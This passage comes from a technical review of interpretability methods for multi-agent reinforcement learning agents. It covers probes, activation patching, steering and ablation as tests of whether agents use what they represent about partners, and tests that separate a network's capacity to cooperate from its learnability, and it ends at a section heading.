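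Messages can carry information even when the receiver ignores them. Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one throughout training, so signalling could not help the agents. The messages that agents tried to send were still as informative as before (0.20), and nearly as informative (0.17) when the layer that produces messages was left untrained. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.03. The shared layers had learned to separate situations by the agent's intended action, and the messages reflected this separation. Probes could also predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone as with the message included, so the receiver had little need for the messages.

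Agents do use messages when they have no other way to get the information. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a game designed around a private target. In that game, changing the message changed the receiver's action probability by 0.998 on average, and shuffling the messages reduced the receiver's accuracy to near chance.

Reward is a less direct test of whether agents use the messages they receive. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that a drop in success after removing the communication channel doesn't prove much, because the extra network components may have aided learning without carrying messages.

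Agents can also listen to messages to different degrees. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) counts how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. An agent that reacts only to whether a message arrived scores low on this count. Similarly, an agent whose hidden state distinguishes ten partner types may act on only one distinction, such as whether the partner ever cooperates.

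Cope and Schoots also describe memory as a state that an agent sends to itself, so the parallel with probing is close. A probe on the hidden state measures only signalling, so a researcher who wants to measure listening has to change the state and see how the policy responds.

### What probes are still good for

Probes are better at ruling out use than at establishing it. Suppose the policy computes its action scores from the hidden state through a single linear layer, and the score for cooperating is higher on average with one partner type than with the other. The average hidden state must then differ between the types, so a linear probe with enough data will beat chance. If the probe doesn't beat chance, the type has no such average effect on the agent's choice. The researcher should fit the probe separately for each payoff table, because opposite reactions to the same type can cancel out,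 as they did with the pooled messages.

A probe's failure is especially informative when the agent's behaviour agrees with it. In one task in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, an agent partly controls a sequence of zeros and ones and receives a reward if the number of ones ends up even. Agents trained with a weak method reached 66 percent of the best possible success rate, compared with 67 percent for random play. Linear probes for whether the count was currently even stayed at chance. With the digits coded as +1 and −1, this variable is the product of the digits, so the agents could have tracked it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss. But they did no better than random play, so there was no sign that they used it.

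Probing also takes less compute than intervening, because the researcher can record the activations once and then probe every layer and time step, whereas each intervention requires new runs of the agent. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) therefore recommends using probes to decide where to intervene first. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a search guided only by linear probes would have given low priority to the middle-layer patches in Huang and Chang's network.

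For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses the information. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict when an agent will need something from its memory, and limits its claims to prediction. Similarly, a probe that gives early warning of a co-player's defection could be useful to an operator even if the agent doesn't use the information.

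A researcher can also restrict a probe to the directions of the hidden state that affect the agent's current action. An agent that chooses among six actions through one linear layer has at most five such directions, because only the differences between action scores matter. In the idle-unit network, such a probe would perform at chance. In a recurrent network, however, the remaining directions can still affect later actions.

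Limiting a linear probe to a subspace of the activations may reduce its accuracy only slightly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) did this for language models. The resulting directions were 17 to 118 percent better at changing the models' output and only 3 percent worse at detecting the concept.

An agent is more likely to use a partner variable if the variable is much easier to decode from the trained agent than from an untrained copy. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar pattern in vision networks trained to classify images by shape, texture or colour. The feature a network needed generally became easier to decode than before training, while the other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

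A trained network that doesn't show the behaviour being studied can serve as another baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a large language model predicted an unusual kind of response with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a small model that never responded in that way, so properties of the prompts accounted for much of the larger model's score. The remaining difference is more interesting, but it may arise only because the larger model represents the prompts in more detail.

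A probe may predict a partner's type clearly better from a trained reinforcement learning agent than from an untrained network, even if the agent treats every partner alike. This can happen when the agent computes its policy and its estimate of future reward from the same hidden state. Training can then strengthen the representation of the partner's type because it improves the reward estimate, which isn't used to choose actions after training. To check this explanation, the researcher can train another agent with separate networks for the policy and the reward estimate, and probe only the policy network. If the advantage over an untrained network disappears, the reward estimate was probably responsible for it.

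## Changing the representation and watching the behaviour

A researcher can test whether an agent uses what it represents about its partner by changing the representation while the agent plays and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Patching replaces activations with ones recorded in another episode, steering adds a chosen vector to them, and ablation removes particular units or directions.

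### Swapping memories between matched episodes

Patching can give an agent the memory it would have had with a different partner. Suppose a researcher records the hidden state $h^A$ in an episode with a partner of type A, and $h^B$ at the same step of an episode with a partner of type B. The simplest patch replaces all of $h^A$ with $h^B$, and the agent then keeps playing with partner A.

The two episodes should differ only in the partner's type, so the time step, the payoffs, the current observation and the agent's own past actions should all match. Otherwise the agent may behave differently after the swap for an unrelated reason, for example because it was about to deliver a soup in the other episode.

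In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, researchers can make the agent defect in the first five rounds, once against tit-for-tat and once against the unconditional defector. This gives a matched pair of histories that differ only in the co-player's first move. The researchers then swap the agent's hidden states between the two games and let it choose its own moves again.

Without the swap, the agent should start cooperating with tit-for-tat. Cooperating in rounds 6 to 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14 points, compared with 5 for defecting throughout. Cooperating with the defector earns 0 points. If the agent has learned to treat the two co-players differently in this situation, the swap should make it cooperate with the defector and keep defecting against tit-for-tat.

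If the network computes its action from the hidden state alone, replacing the whole state must produce the action from the other episode, so the researcher learns no more from the first action after the swap than from comparing the two original episodes. Later actions are more informative because they show how long the substituted memory keeps affecting the agent as it gathers new evidence about its real partner.

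To find out which part of the hidden state matters, the researcher can patch only some directions:

$$h'=h^A+VV^\top(h^B-h^A).$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, such as the directions that a probe uses to read the partner's type. The intervention leaves the part of the representation perpendicular to these columns unchanged. Ostrow and colleagues used an intervention of this form in matching pennies.

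One control is a swap between two episodes with the same type of partner, matched in the same way. If this also changes the agent's behaviour, the change must come from something other than the partner's type. Another control is to patch an unrelated variable that is just as easy to decode, such as a meaningless symbol on the screen. This should not affect how the agent treats its partner.

### Steering and ablation

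Steering needs no second episode. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and sets

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak test. If only five directions of a 128-unit hidden state affect the current action, as with six actions and a linear output layer, a random vector has on average 5/128 of its squared length, or about 4 percent, in those directions. A direction chosen with a probe can have more effect just because it carries some information about the agent's next move. It therefore helps to also steer an unrelated variable known to affect the agent's actions, and to check that the two interventions change different behaviour.

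The duration of the push also matters. A single push soon fades in a unit that forgets quickly. Repeating the push at every step prevents it from fading, but in a unit that forgets slowly the pushes add up. If $v$ has length 1, the researcher can avoid both problems by holding the state at a fixed value $c$ along that direction:

$$h'=h+(c-v^\top h)\,v.$$

If the researcher wants the agent to act as if it has a certain type of partner, a sensible choice for $c$ is the average of $v^\top h$ when the agent plays with partners of that type.

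Ablation replaces the chosen directions with their average value $\bar h$, so that they no longer vary with the partner:

$$h'=h-VV^\top(h-\bar h).$$

Many studies ablate by setting activations to zero instead of their average, which can insert false information. If a unit's activation averages 3 with slow partners and 5 with fast ones, setting it to zero may make the agent act as though its partner were extremely slow. The control for ablation removes other directions that vary as much as the chosen ones. Ideally, these control directions should also affect the agent's actions as much as the chosen ones do, since the network may hardly use some of its most variable directions.

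### Behaviour suited to the substituted partner

After any of these interventions, the researcher can look at the agent's action probabilities, its total reward, or whether it now behaves as it would with the other type of partner. The last is the most informative. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of some action with each type of partner in matched situations, and $p'$ is the probability after the intervention, then

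$$\frac{p'-p_A}{p_B-p_A}$$

is the fraction of the normal difference that the intervention reproduces. Suppose a kitchen agent asks a slow server to serve with probability 0.2 and a fast one with probability 0.9. If giving it the memory of a fast server raises the first figure to 0.55, the intervention reproduces half of the difference. A fraction well above 1 is a warning sign, because the edit is then having more effect than an actual change of partner.

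Some studies report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a probability distribution has changed. It is positive whichever way the probabilities move, so it can't distinguish the predicted change from any other.

Total reward is harder to interpret because co-players respond to what the agent does. An agent that cooperates with grim trigger until the last of ten rounds earns 32 points. If an intervention causes one defection in round two and the agent then defects for the rest of the game, it earns 3 + 5 + 8 × 1 = 16, half as much. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that measuring only the immediate output can miss such consequences, so it combines comparisons of single outputs with full games played under ablation.

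We would also expect reward to fall after any damage to the network, so an improvement is more convincing. For example, Mon-Williams and colleagues propose giving an agent its hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner and testing whether it adapts faster. The researcher could also restore a hidden state in the middle of an episode, when a familiar partner replaces the current one.

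### Steering plans in Sokoban

The best example to follow for this kind of work is a study of a single agent. For every square of the board, Bush and colleagues probed their Sokoban agent for the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either answer could also be "never". The decoded answers formed connected routes across the board that looked like plans.

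To test whether the agent followed these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a slightly longer one. The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square, so they could edit one square at a time. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. They repeated the first edit at every step, but the second only until the agent had moved onto the square or pushed the box off it.

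An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. This is a good criterion because an agent damaged by the intervention would usually fail to solve the level at all. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
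|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The trained probes' vectors succeeded more often than random vectors in every comparison. But random vectors still redirected the agent in about 30 percent of levels in five of the six comparisons. For the agent's route, success rates varied widely between random vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Adding almost any vector to the squares on the short route may sometimes make them look blocked, which would be enough to send the agent the long way round. The clearest result is for the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors rarely worked.

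Other results support the claim that the agent uses its plans. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, editing a few squares changed the decoded plan on others, so that the plan followed the long route. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved, as expected if the agent used the time to refine a plan. Among versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans were easier to decode generally gained more from such pauses.

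These plans all concerned the agent's own behaviour. A partner's type has no natural place on the board, so a researcher can't change it by editing one square. Success still means that the agent does something competent that makes sense only if it has acted on the new information.

### Removing named facts about a teammate

With an ordinary network, the researcher first has to find where it represents the partner. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, avoided this problem by building the representation into the agent. One part of their network turns the observation into estimates of named facts, such as where the teammate is, which way it is facing and whether it is carrying soup. The other part chooses an action using only these estimates. Training minimises

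$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_C,$$

where the first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss and the second measures the errors in the estimates. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much those errors count.

Grupen (2023) describes the experiments in detail in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. In one kitchen, each of two cooks had its own supply of ingredients and tools, so they could work together or separately. Replacing everything the agents estimated about each other with fixed values drastically reduced reward for a pair that divided the work, but made no difference to a pair that worked on opposite sides of the kitchen. In another kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, and they had to pass items across it. There, the same replacement reduced reward to almost nothing for every trained pair.

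Grupen then replaced the estimates about the teammate one at a time. In a coordinating pair, reward fell only when he replaced the teammate's orientation. This loss could have been an artefact, because the policy might never have encountered a fixed orientation. To check, he took the network's average output for the direction the teammate faced most often and used it to represent each of the four directions in turn. Reward fell whether or not the substituted direction was familiar. When he trained new agents without orientation among the named facts, they relied mainly on whether the teammate had soup.

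These interventions changed information about the teammate more specifically than those in most other studies, because each edited number had a known meaning. But the numbers could still have carried other information. For example, an estimate of the teammate's orientation might also have encoded how busy the teammate was, if that helped the agent earn reward. Grupen tested for such hidden information by replacing all the estimates with the true values, and reward fell only slightly. However, he ran this test on agents from a different game, so it doesn't establish whether the cooks' estimates carried hidden information.

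The main measure was also a loss of reward, which shows that the agents needed the information but doesn't show how they used it. A sharper test would replace one represented orientation with another and predict the resulting action. For example, the researcher might predict that an agent will step forward to hand over a dish when its teammate is represented as facing the counter.

Another experiment shows that reward can be misleading when several agents interact. In a game called Clean Up, agents pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Agent 1 used its estimates of agent 4, which did the cleaning, to decide when to go for apples. Altering those estimates made agent 1 collide with agent 2, and both lost reward. Their rewards therefore rose and fell together across interventions, which could be mistaken for coordination.

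These agents learned their estimates from labels, so the experiments do not show whether an agent trained only for reward would represent its teammate. The agents also had no memory, so the facts they estimated were about the present scene, not the teammate's type or past behaviour.

### Waiting for a partner

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied agents that trained without such labels. They first taught pairs of mice to poke their noses into two ports at almost the same time to get water. They then trained ten pairs of artificial agents on a similar task in a grid divided in two. Each agent has to reach a "nose-poke" square on its own side within two steps of its partner and then go to a water square. A successful trial earns 4 points, a poke without the partner loses half a point, and any other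 step loses a tenth of a point. The squares move after each successful trial, so the agents can't repeat a fixed route.

Each agent's recurrent network has 256 units and receives both agents' positions as input. The agents learned to wait when their partner was still far from its square. Jiang and colleagues looked for units that might control this behaviour. They called a unit a "hold" unit if it was more active when the agent was close to its square and its partner was far away, and a "proceed" unit if it was more active when both were close.

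Jiang and colleagues then set the activations of up to 40 units of one kind to zero and let the agents play. Zeroing the proceed units made the agents poke 73 percent less often. When the hold units were zeroed, the agents poked about as often, but more of their pokes were made without their partner. Both changes reduced the number of successful trials. Zeroing random units had little effect, even when there were enough of them to match the variance of the hold or proceed units.

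General damage does not easily explain both results, because removing each group of units had a different effect, and each effect fits the group's supposed role. The hold units provide the better evidence, because agents without them could still find their squares but apparently no longer waited. The drop in pokes after removing the proceed units could also mean that the agents had trouble finding the square. One could test this by checking whether they still reached the water square as quickly after a successful poke, since this requires navigation but no coordination.

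The way that the study selected units leaves another gap. Let $s$ and $p$ be the agent's and its partner's distances from their squares. A hold unit is one whose activity correlates with $p-s$. Suppose a unit tracks only the agent's own closeness, $-s$. If the two distances are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(-s,\;p-s)}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma^2}\approx0.71.$$

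A unit that contains no information about the partner can therefore count as a hold unit. When the agents approach their squares together, a unit that tracks one agent's distance will also correlate with the other agent's distance, so it can count as a proceed unit. Jiang and colleagues removed the most strongly correlated units first, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Patching could isolate the information about the partner. The researcher would find two moments when the agent was in the same place and heading for the same square, but its partner was near in the first and far away in the second. Copying only the hold units' activations from the second moment into the first should make the agent wait, even though its partner is ready.

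### Removing activity that two agents share

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, removed directions instead of units and chose the directions without behavioural labels. They trained ten pairs of agents in a 10 × 10 grid. An "explorer" earned reward for visiting new squares, and a "chaser" also earned reward for colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units and saw only part of the grid.

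The researchers recorded both networks during play and looked for activity that rose and fell together. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' standardised activations over time, the method finds unit vectors $w_X$ and $w_Y$ that maximise the covariance between $Xw_X$ and $Yw_Y$. It then finds further pairs of directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Trained pairs had many shared directions, while agents trained without rewards for interacting had almost none, even when they could see each other.

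Zhang and colleagues put the chaser's ten most strongly shared directions into the columns of a matrix $P$ and computed its actions from

$$(I-PP^\top)h_t$$

instead of $h_t$. Over 100 new episodes, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away from it. As a control, they removed 25 other directions that together had about as much variance, and this produced no significant decline.

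The chaser therefore probably needs something in the shared directions to chase, but that may not be information about its partner. Two networks' activity can rise and fall together because their actions are coordinated. If the explorer runs left and the chaser follows, signals for the chaser's own movement will vary with activity in the explorer's network. Removing those signals would make the chaser worse at following anything. The researchers did rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the shared activity arises only because both agents take identical actions.

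The chaser also has the goal of visiting new squares. If it still did this as efficiently after the ablation, the damage would be specific to interaction, but Zhang and colleagues report only the three measures of chasing for this experiment. The control directions matched the shared ones in variance, but the chaser has only four actions, so most of that variance may not have affected what it did. A fairer control would use directions that contribute as much to the action scores as the shared ones do.

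### The agent that knew where its partner was going

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* tried to apply Bush and colleagues' method to a partner in the three-corridor world, where each agent's goal is hidden from the other. The experiment was small, and its author describes it as a quick proof of concept. A linear probe identified the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start and 0.903 by step five.

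The author then added the probe's vector for a different corridor to the agent's memory while it was playing. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour stayed the same. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor changed the probabilities more than a random vector did, and its effect was 1.35 times as large. Given how much the effects of random vectors varied in the Sokoban study, this difference could easily be due to chance.

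In a follow-up experiment in Overcooked, adding a probe's vector for "dish" to an agent's 64-number memory lowered the team's score by 20 points. The author couldn't tell why, because the vector didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

The experiment can't establish that the corridor agent represented its partner's destination but didn't use it. The agent's destination was fixed, so information about its partner could matter only when the two were about to collide. A more sensitive test would have checked whether the agent waited at those moments. The effect of a single push may also have faded as the agent continued to observe its partner, whereas Bush and colleagues repeated their edits.

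The post favours another explanation, that the direction a probe uses to read a variable may differ from the one the policy uses.

### How steering along a perfect probe can do nothing

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let $b$ be +1 if the co-player reciprocates and −1 if it always defects. Let $n$ be an unrelated signal that varies around zero independently of $b$, and let the hidden state be

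$$h=(b+n,\;n).$$

The probe direction $(1,-1)$ subtracts the second unit from the first and gives $b$ exactly. The second unit contains no information about the co-player, and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise in the first.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(h_1+h_2)}}.$$

The agent's policy uses the direction $(1,1)$, and $h_1+h_2=b+2n$, so the agent is more likely to cooperate with a co-player that reciprocates. This direction is perpendicular to the probe's, so steering along the probe adds as much to one unit as it subtracts from the other and leaves the sum unchanged. The possible edits for a defector with $n=0$ are as follows.

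| Edit | Hidden state | Probe reads | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | 12% |
| Add the probe direction (1, −1) | (0, −1) | +1 | 12% |
| Add the difference of class means (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | 88% |

After the first edit, the probe classifies the co-player as reciprocating, but the agent behaves exactly as before. The state (0, −1) also occurs naturally, with a reciprocating co-player and $n=-1$. The edit changes both $b$ and $n$, and the effects of these changes on the policy cancel out.

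The second edit uses the average hidden state for each type of co-player, which is (1, 0) for reciprocators and (−1, 0) for defectors. Adding the difference between these averages changes $b$ but not $n$, so the agent responds as it would to a real change of co-player.

Ablation can fail in the same way. Removing the probe direction from $h$ leaves both units equal to $(b+2n)/2$, so their sum is still $b+2n$. The agent behaves exactly as before, even though the probe read the co-player's type perfectly from the removed direction. Removing the direction $(1,0)$ instead leaves $(0,n)$, and the agent can no longer respond to the type.

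Neuroscientists have the same problem when they interpret decoders of brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder can give weight to a source with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise. The usual remedy, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* also applies, converts the decoder's weights $w$ into a pattern

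$$a=\frac{\Sigma_h w}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, if the two types are equally common and $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\Sigma_h w=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma^2&\sigma^2\\ \sigma^2&\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the variance of the probe's output is 1. The pattern therefore points along the difference of class means.

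The difference of means can mislead in the opposite way if the two types differ in other respects. Suppose one unit stores the co-player's type, another stores the agent's planned move, and the policy depends only on the plan. If the agent normally plans to cooperate with reciprocators and defect against defectors, the average states will differ in both units. Adding the difference will change the agent's move, even though the unit for the type has no effect on it. The researcher can avoid this by computing the means from episodes in which the agent planned the same move with both types. The stored type may still have helped form the plan at an earlier step, so intervening there is also worthwhile.

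### Copies that fill in for each other

An intervention can also fail because the network stores the same information twice. Suppose two units both equal $b$, and the agent cooperates whenever their sum is positive. The sum is 2 with a reciprocating co-player and −2 with a defector. Setting either unit to zero changes the sums to 1 and −1, so the agent makes the same choices. A researcher who tests the units one at a time might wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither.

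Removing both copies at once shows their role. In a larger network, the researcher can look for copies by repeatedly training a probe and removing its directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. But each round removes more of the network's activity, which makes it harder to attribute any loss of performance to the loss of information about the partner's type.

A recurrent agent can also restore the information by observing its partner again. Swapping hidden states late in an episode may have little lasting effect if two or three more observations are enough to identify the partner. The forced-defection game avoids this problem at first, because the two co-players behave identically as long as the agent keeps defecting.

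### Effects the network would not produce by itself

Some interventions change behaviour in the predicted way through a route the network doesn't normally use. This can happen when an edit creates a combination of activations that never occurs during ordinary play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses artificial examples to show that such combinations can activate hidden pathways and appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. They can also cause changes that go unnoticed until the network encounters a different situation.

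To reduce this risk, the researcher can measure the distance from each edited state to its nearest neighbours among recorded states, and compare this with the usual distance between neighbours. Testing several edit strengths also helps. If behaviour changes only when the edit is much larger than the natural difference between partner types, the result is weak evidence about ordinary play.

Patching a few directions can be misleading even when the edit is small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units, adapted here to a partner of type $b$. Let $h_1=b$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=b$, and let the score for cooperating be $2h_2+h_3$. The first unit contains the partner's type but doesn't affect the score, while the second could affect the score but never varies. Only the third passes the type on to the policy.

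With a defector, the state is (−1, 0, −1) and the score is −1. The researcher patches the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ using the state for a reciprocating partner, (1, 0, 1). This changes the hidden state by

$$vv^\top(2,0,2)^\top=(1,1,0)^\top,$$

which gives (0, 1, −1) and raises the score to 1. Patching the third unit alone would also raise it to 1. The direction $v$ thus seems to be where the network keeps the type it uses, although it doesn't include the third unit at all. The patch has taken variation from a unit with no influence and used it to switch on one that is normally silent.

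Splitting the direction into its two parts exposes the problem. The first unit can't affect the score, so the researcher drops it and patches only the second. That unit is 0 in both episodes, so the patch does nothing. If the patch had still changed the score, the effect would have been more likely to reflect how the network normally works.

Another check is to compare the partial patch with a patch of the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language model experiment in which patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8 percent. It adds that such an edit is never larger than the natural difference between the two states, so checking the edit's size will not reveal the problem. Some researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. For an agent and its partner,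 though, the question is how the agent uses its own memory during ordinary play. If swapping the whole memory between matched episodes changes nothing, a large effect from swapping one direction of it is poor evidence that the agent uses that direction.

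## What decodable but unused information says about failed cooperation

Suppose an agent defects against co-players that would have reciprocated. A probe recovers the co-player's type from the agent's hidden state, but editing that information doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The probe supports only part of the conclusion that the network could have cooperated and training failed to make it do so, though the whole conclusion may be true.

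### Two claims about the weights

Let $\pi_w$ be the policy that the network computes with weights $w$, and let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward with a stated set of co-players. The researcher picks a target score $v$ that only a suitably cooperative policy can reach. In the ten-round game against tit-for-tat or an unconditional defector, a target of 19 would work, because no fixed sequence of moves averages more than 16.5. The network has the capacity to cooperate if

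$$\exists\,w:\; V(\pi_w)\ge v .$$

Training starts from random weights and samples random episodes. Let $s$ stand for all this randomness, and $A(s)$ for the weights that the training procedure returns within its budget. Cooperation is learnable if

$$\Pr_s\big[V(\pi_{A(s)})\ge v\big]\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate that the researcher will tolerate.

A network has the capacity to cooperate if some setting of its weights would produce cooperation, even if training never finds that setting. One cooperative run in fifty proves that such weights exist. Fifty failed runs are good evidence that this training procedure rarely produces cooperation, but they don't show whether the network could cooperate with different weights. Someone who blames training for the failure therefore needs separate evidence that suitable weights exist.

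Some agents lack the capacity to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán notes that a policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. A memoryless network that doesn't observe the last round therefore can't sustain cooperation, however large it is. A recurrent network with 128 units has far more memory than these strategies need, so capacity is unlikely to be an obstacle in a simple matrix game. In a kitchen game, nobody knows how large a network the best policy requires.

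### What the probe contributes

A successful probe shows that the network can represent the information, because the trained network already does. The network may still be unable to use that information to choose the right moves.

In one special case, a linear probe comes close to showing that an agent could cooperate using information it already encodes. Suppose the agent chooses between cooperating and defecting through a single linear layer, and the probe identifies the co-player's type perfectly. Copying the probe's weights into that layer would give an agent that cooperates with reciprocators and defects against defectors. However, the researcher fitted the probe to games in which the agent defected. Once the agent starts cooperating, it sees different histories, and the probe may not work on the resulting hidden states.

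Success with a nonlinear probe proves less than success with a linear one, because a nonlinear probe can decode information that the agent couldn't use just by changing its output weights. In the product network described earlier, the co-player's type is the product of two hidden units, each +1 or −1, and the network needed an extra layer to act on it. With only a linear output layer, no choice of output weights would make the network cooperate exactly when the two units agree. The type would still be fully decodable, but the agent couldn't act on it without changes to the recurrent part of the network.

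### Training a new head on the frozen state

The most direct follow-up is to freeze the network up to its hidden state, replace the output layer (the head) with a new one of the same form, and train only the new head to imitate a policy that is known to cooperate. Training minimises

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_u(a_i^*\mid h_i),$$

where $u$ stands for the head's weights and $a_i^*$ is the action that the teacher takes in the situation that produced hidden state $h_i$. The frozen body and the new head together are one setting of the original network's weights. If they reach the target score, they prove capacity, and they also show that the failed agent had the necessary information in a form that its own output layer could have used.

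The teacher must not have information that the student lacks. If the teacher is given the co-player's type before the first move, the student can't copy the teacher's opening, and the test result will wrongly look like a lack of capacity. The training data should also include situations that the new head's own actions lead to. The researcher can let the student play, record what the teacher would have done at each step, and retrain the head on those actions.

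Agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of success. Suppose the student matches the teacher in 95 percent of rounds, with independent errors. Against grim trigger, it avoids a mistaken defection in the first nine rounds in only 63 percent of games ($0.95^9$). The researcher should therefore score the student on the reward it earns in play.

Running the same test on an untrained network shows whether training produced the useful hidden state. If a new head works equally well there, the original training did not make the hidden state useful, but the test still shows that a head can use it.

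### Training the whole network to imitate

If the new head fails, the hidden state may lack something the policy needs, or may store it in a form that the head can't use. The next test is to train all the weights of a fresh network to imitate the teacher. If that succeeds, the network has enough capacity to represent the teacher's policy.

A failure to imitate the teacher is harder to interpret, because training may not find weights that would work even if they exist. The researcher should try several sets of initial weights, longer training and larger networks. If large networks learn to imitate the teacher and small ones of the same design repeatedly don't, the most likely explanation is that the small ones lack capacity.

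No published study appears to have run either of these tests on an agent that failed to cooperate.

### Resuming reinforcement learning

Once a network has learned to cooperate by imitation, the researcher can continue training it with the original reinforcement learning procedure. If cooperation persists, the procedure can maintain a cooperative policy but failed to find one. If cooperation fades, the procedure moves the network away from cooperation, so a longer search alone is unlikely to help.

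If the algorithm also trains an estimate of future reward, the researcher should fit this estimate to the imitated policy before resuming training. Otherwise the first updates rely on meaningless values and may destroy cooperation for reasons unrelated to incentives. An agent that resumes training among unconditional defectors should stop cooperating, so the test also needs a version in which the co-players start from the cooperative solution.

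The closest published experiment is in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, which started training from chosen strategies in a group that included naive learners. Naive learners adjust their policies to get more reward without considering how they affect other agents' learning. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from strict tit-for-tat, because other policies changed the naive learners' behaviour faster, but these agents still cooperated fully with each other. A resumption test should therefore measure cooperation rather than similarity to the teacher. Agents that started as unconditional defectors also learned to cooperate, so this training procedure didn't depend on a cooperative start.

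Other procedures do depend on where they start. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained pairs of agents whose policies depended only on the previous round's moves. All of them could have played tit-for-tat, but even under very favourable conditions, self-play failed to find a policy that maintains cooperation. According to the paper, constant defection often has a larger basin of attraction, meaning that training ends there from a wider range of starting points.

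Q-learning estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that if the initial estimates are optimistic enough, two Q-learning players that begin by always defecting end up cooperating. They do so through a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. In a deep network, the initial estimates come from random weights, so the researcher doesn't control them directly. A claim that agents can't learn to cooperate therefore has to specify the starting point as well as the algorithm.

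### Varying the size of the network

If a small network fails to learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning but can imitate the cooperative policy, it has enough capacity. When a larger network succeeds, the extra units must have made the policy easier to learn. Researchers often conclude from the larger network's success alone that the original was too small. To test this, they need to vary the size in both imitation and reinforcement learning.

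Extra units may also fail to help. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, enlarged the recurrent layer of an agent for a cooperative cooking game. Its average reward fell from 163.3 (standard error 10.6) to 145.8 (standard error 5.7). The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agent needed a larger layer.

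The table shows what the tests imply in combination.

| New head on frozen state | Imitation by the whole network | Resumed reinforcement learning | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Cooperation lasts | The agent had usable information, but training didn't find the cooperative policy |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Cooperation fades | The agent had usable information, but training leads away from cooperation |
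| Fails | Succeeds | Cooperation lasts | The network can cooperate, but training didn't produce a hidden state that the head could use |
| Fails | Succeeds | Cooperation fades | The network can cooperate, but training supports neither the representation nor the policy |
| Fails | Succeeds only in larger networks | Possible only in larger networks | The original network was probably too small |
| Fails | Fails at every size | Not possible | Capacity remains unknown, and the teacher or the imitation procedure may be at fault |

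If a new head succeeds but training the whole network by imitation fails, something is wrong with the imitation procedure, because the new head's success proves that suitable weights exist.

### Other reasons why an agent might not use the information

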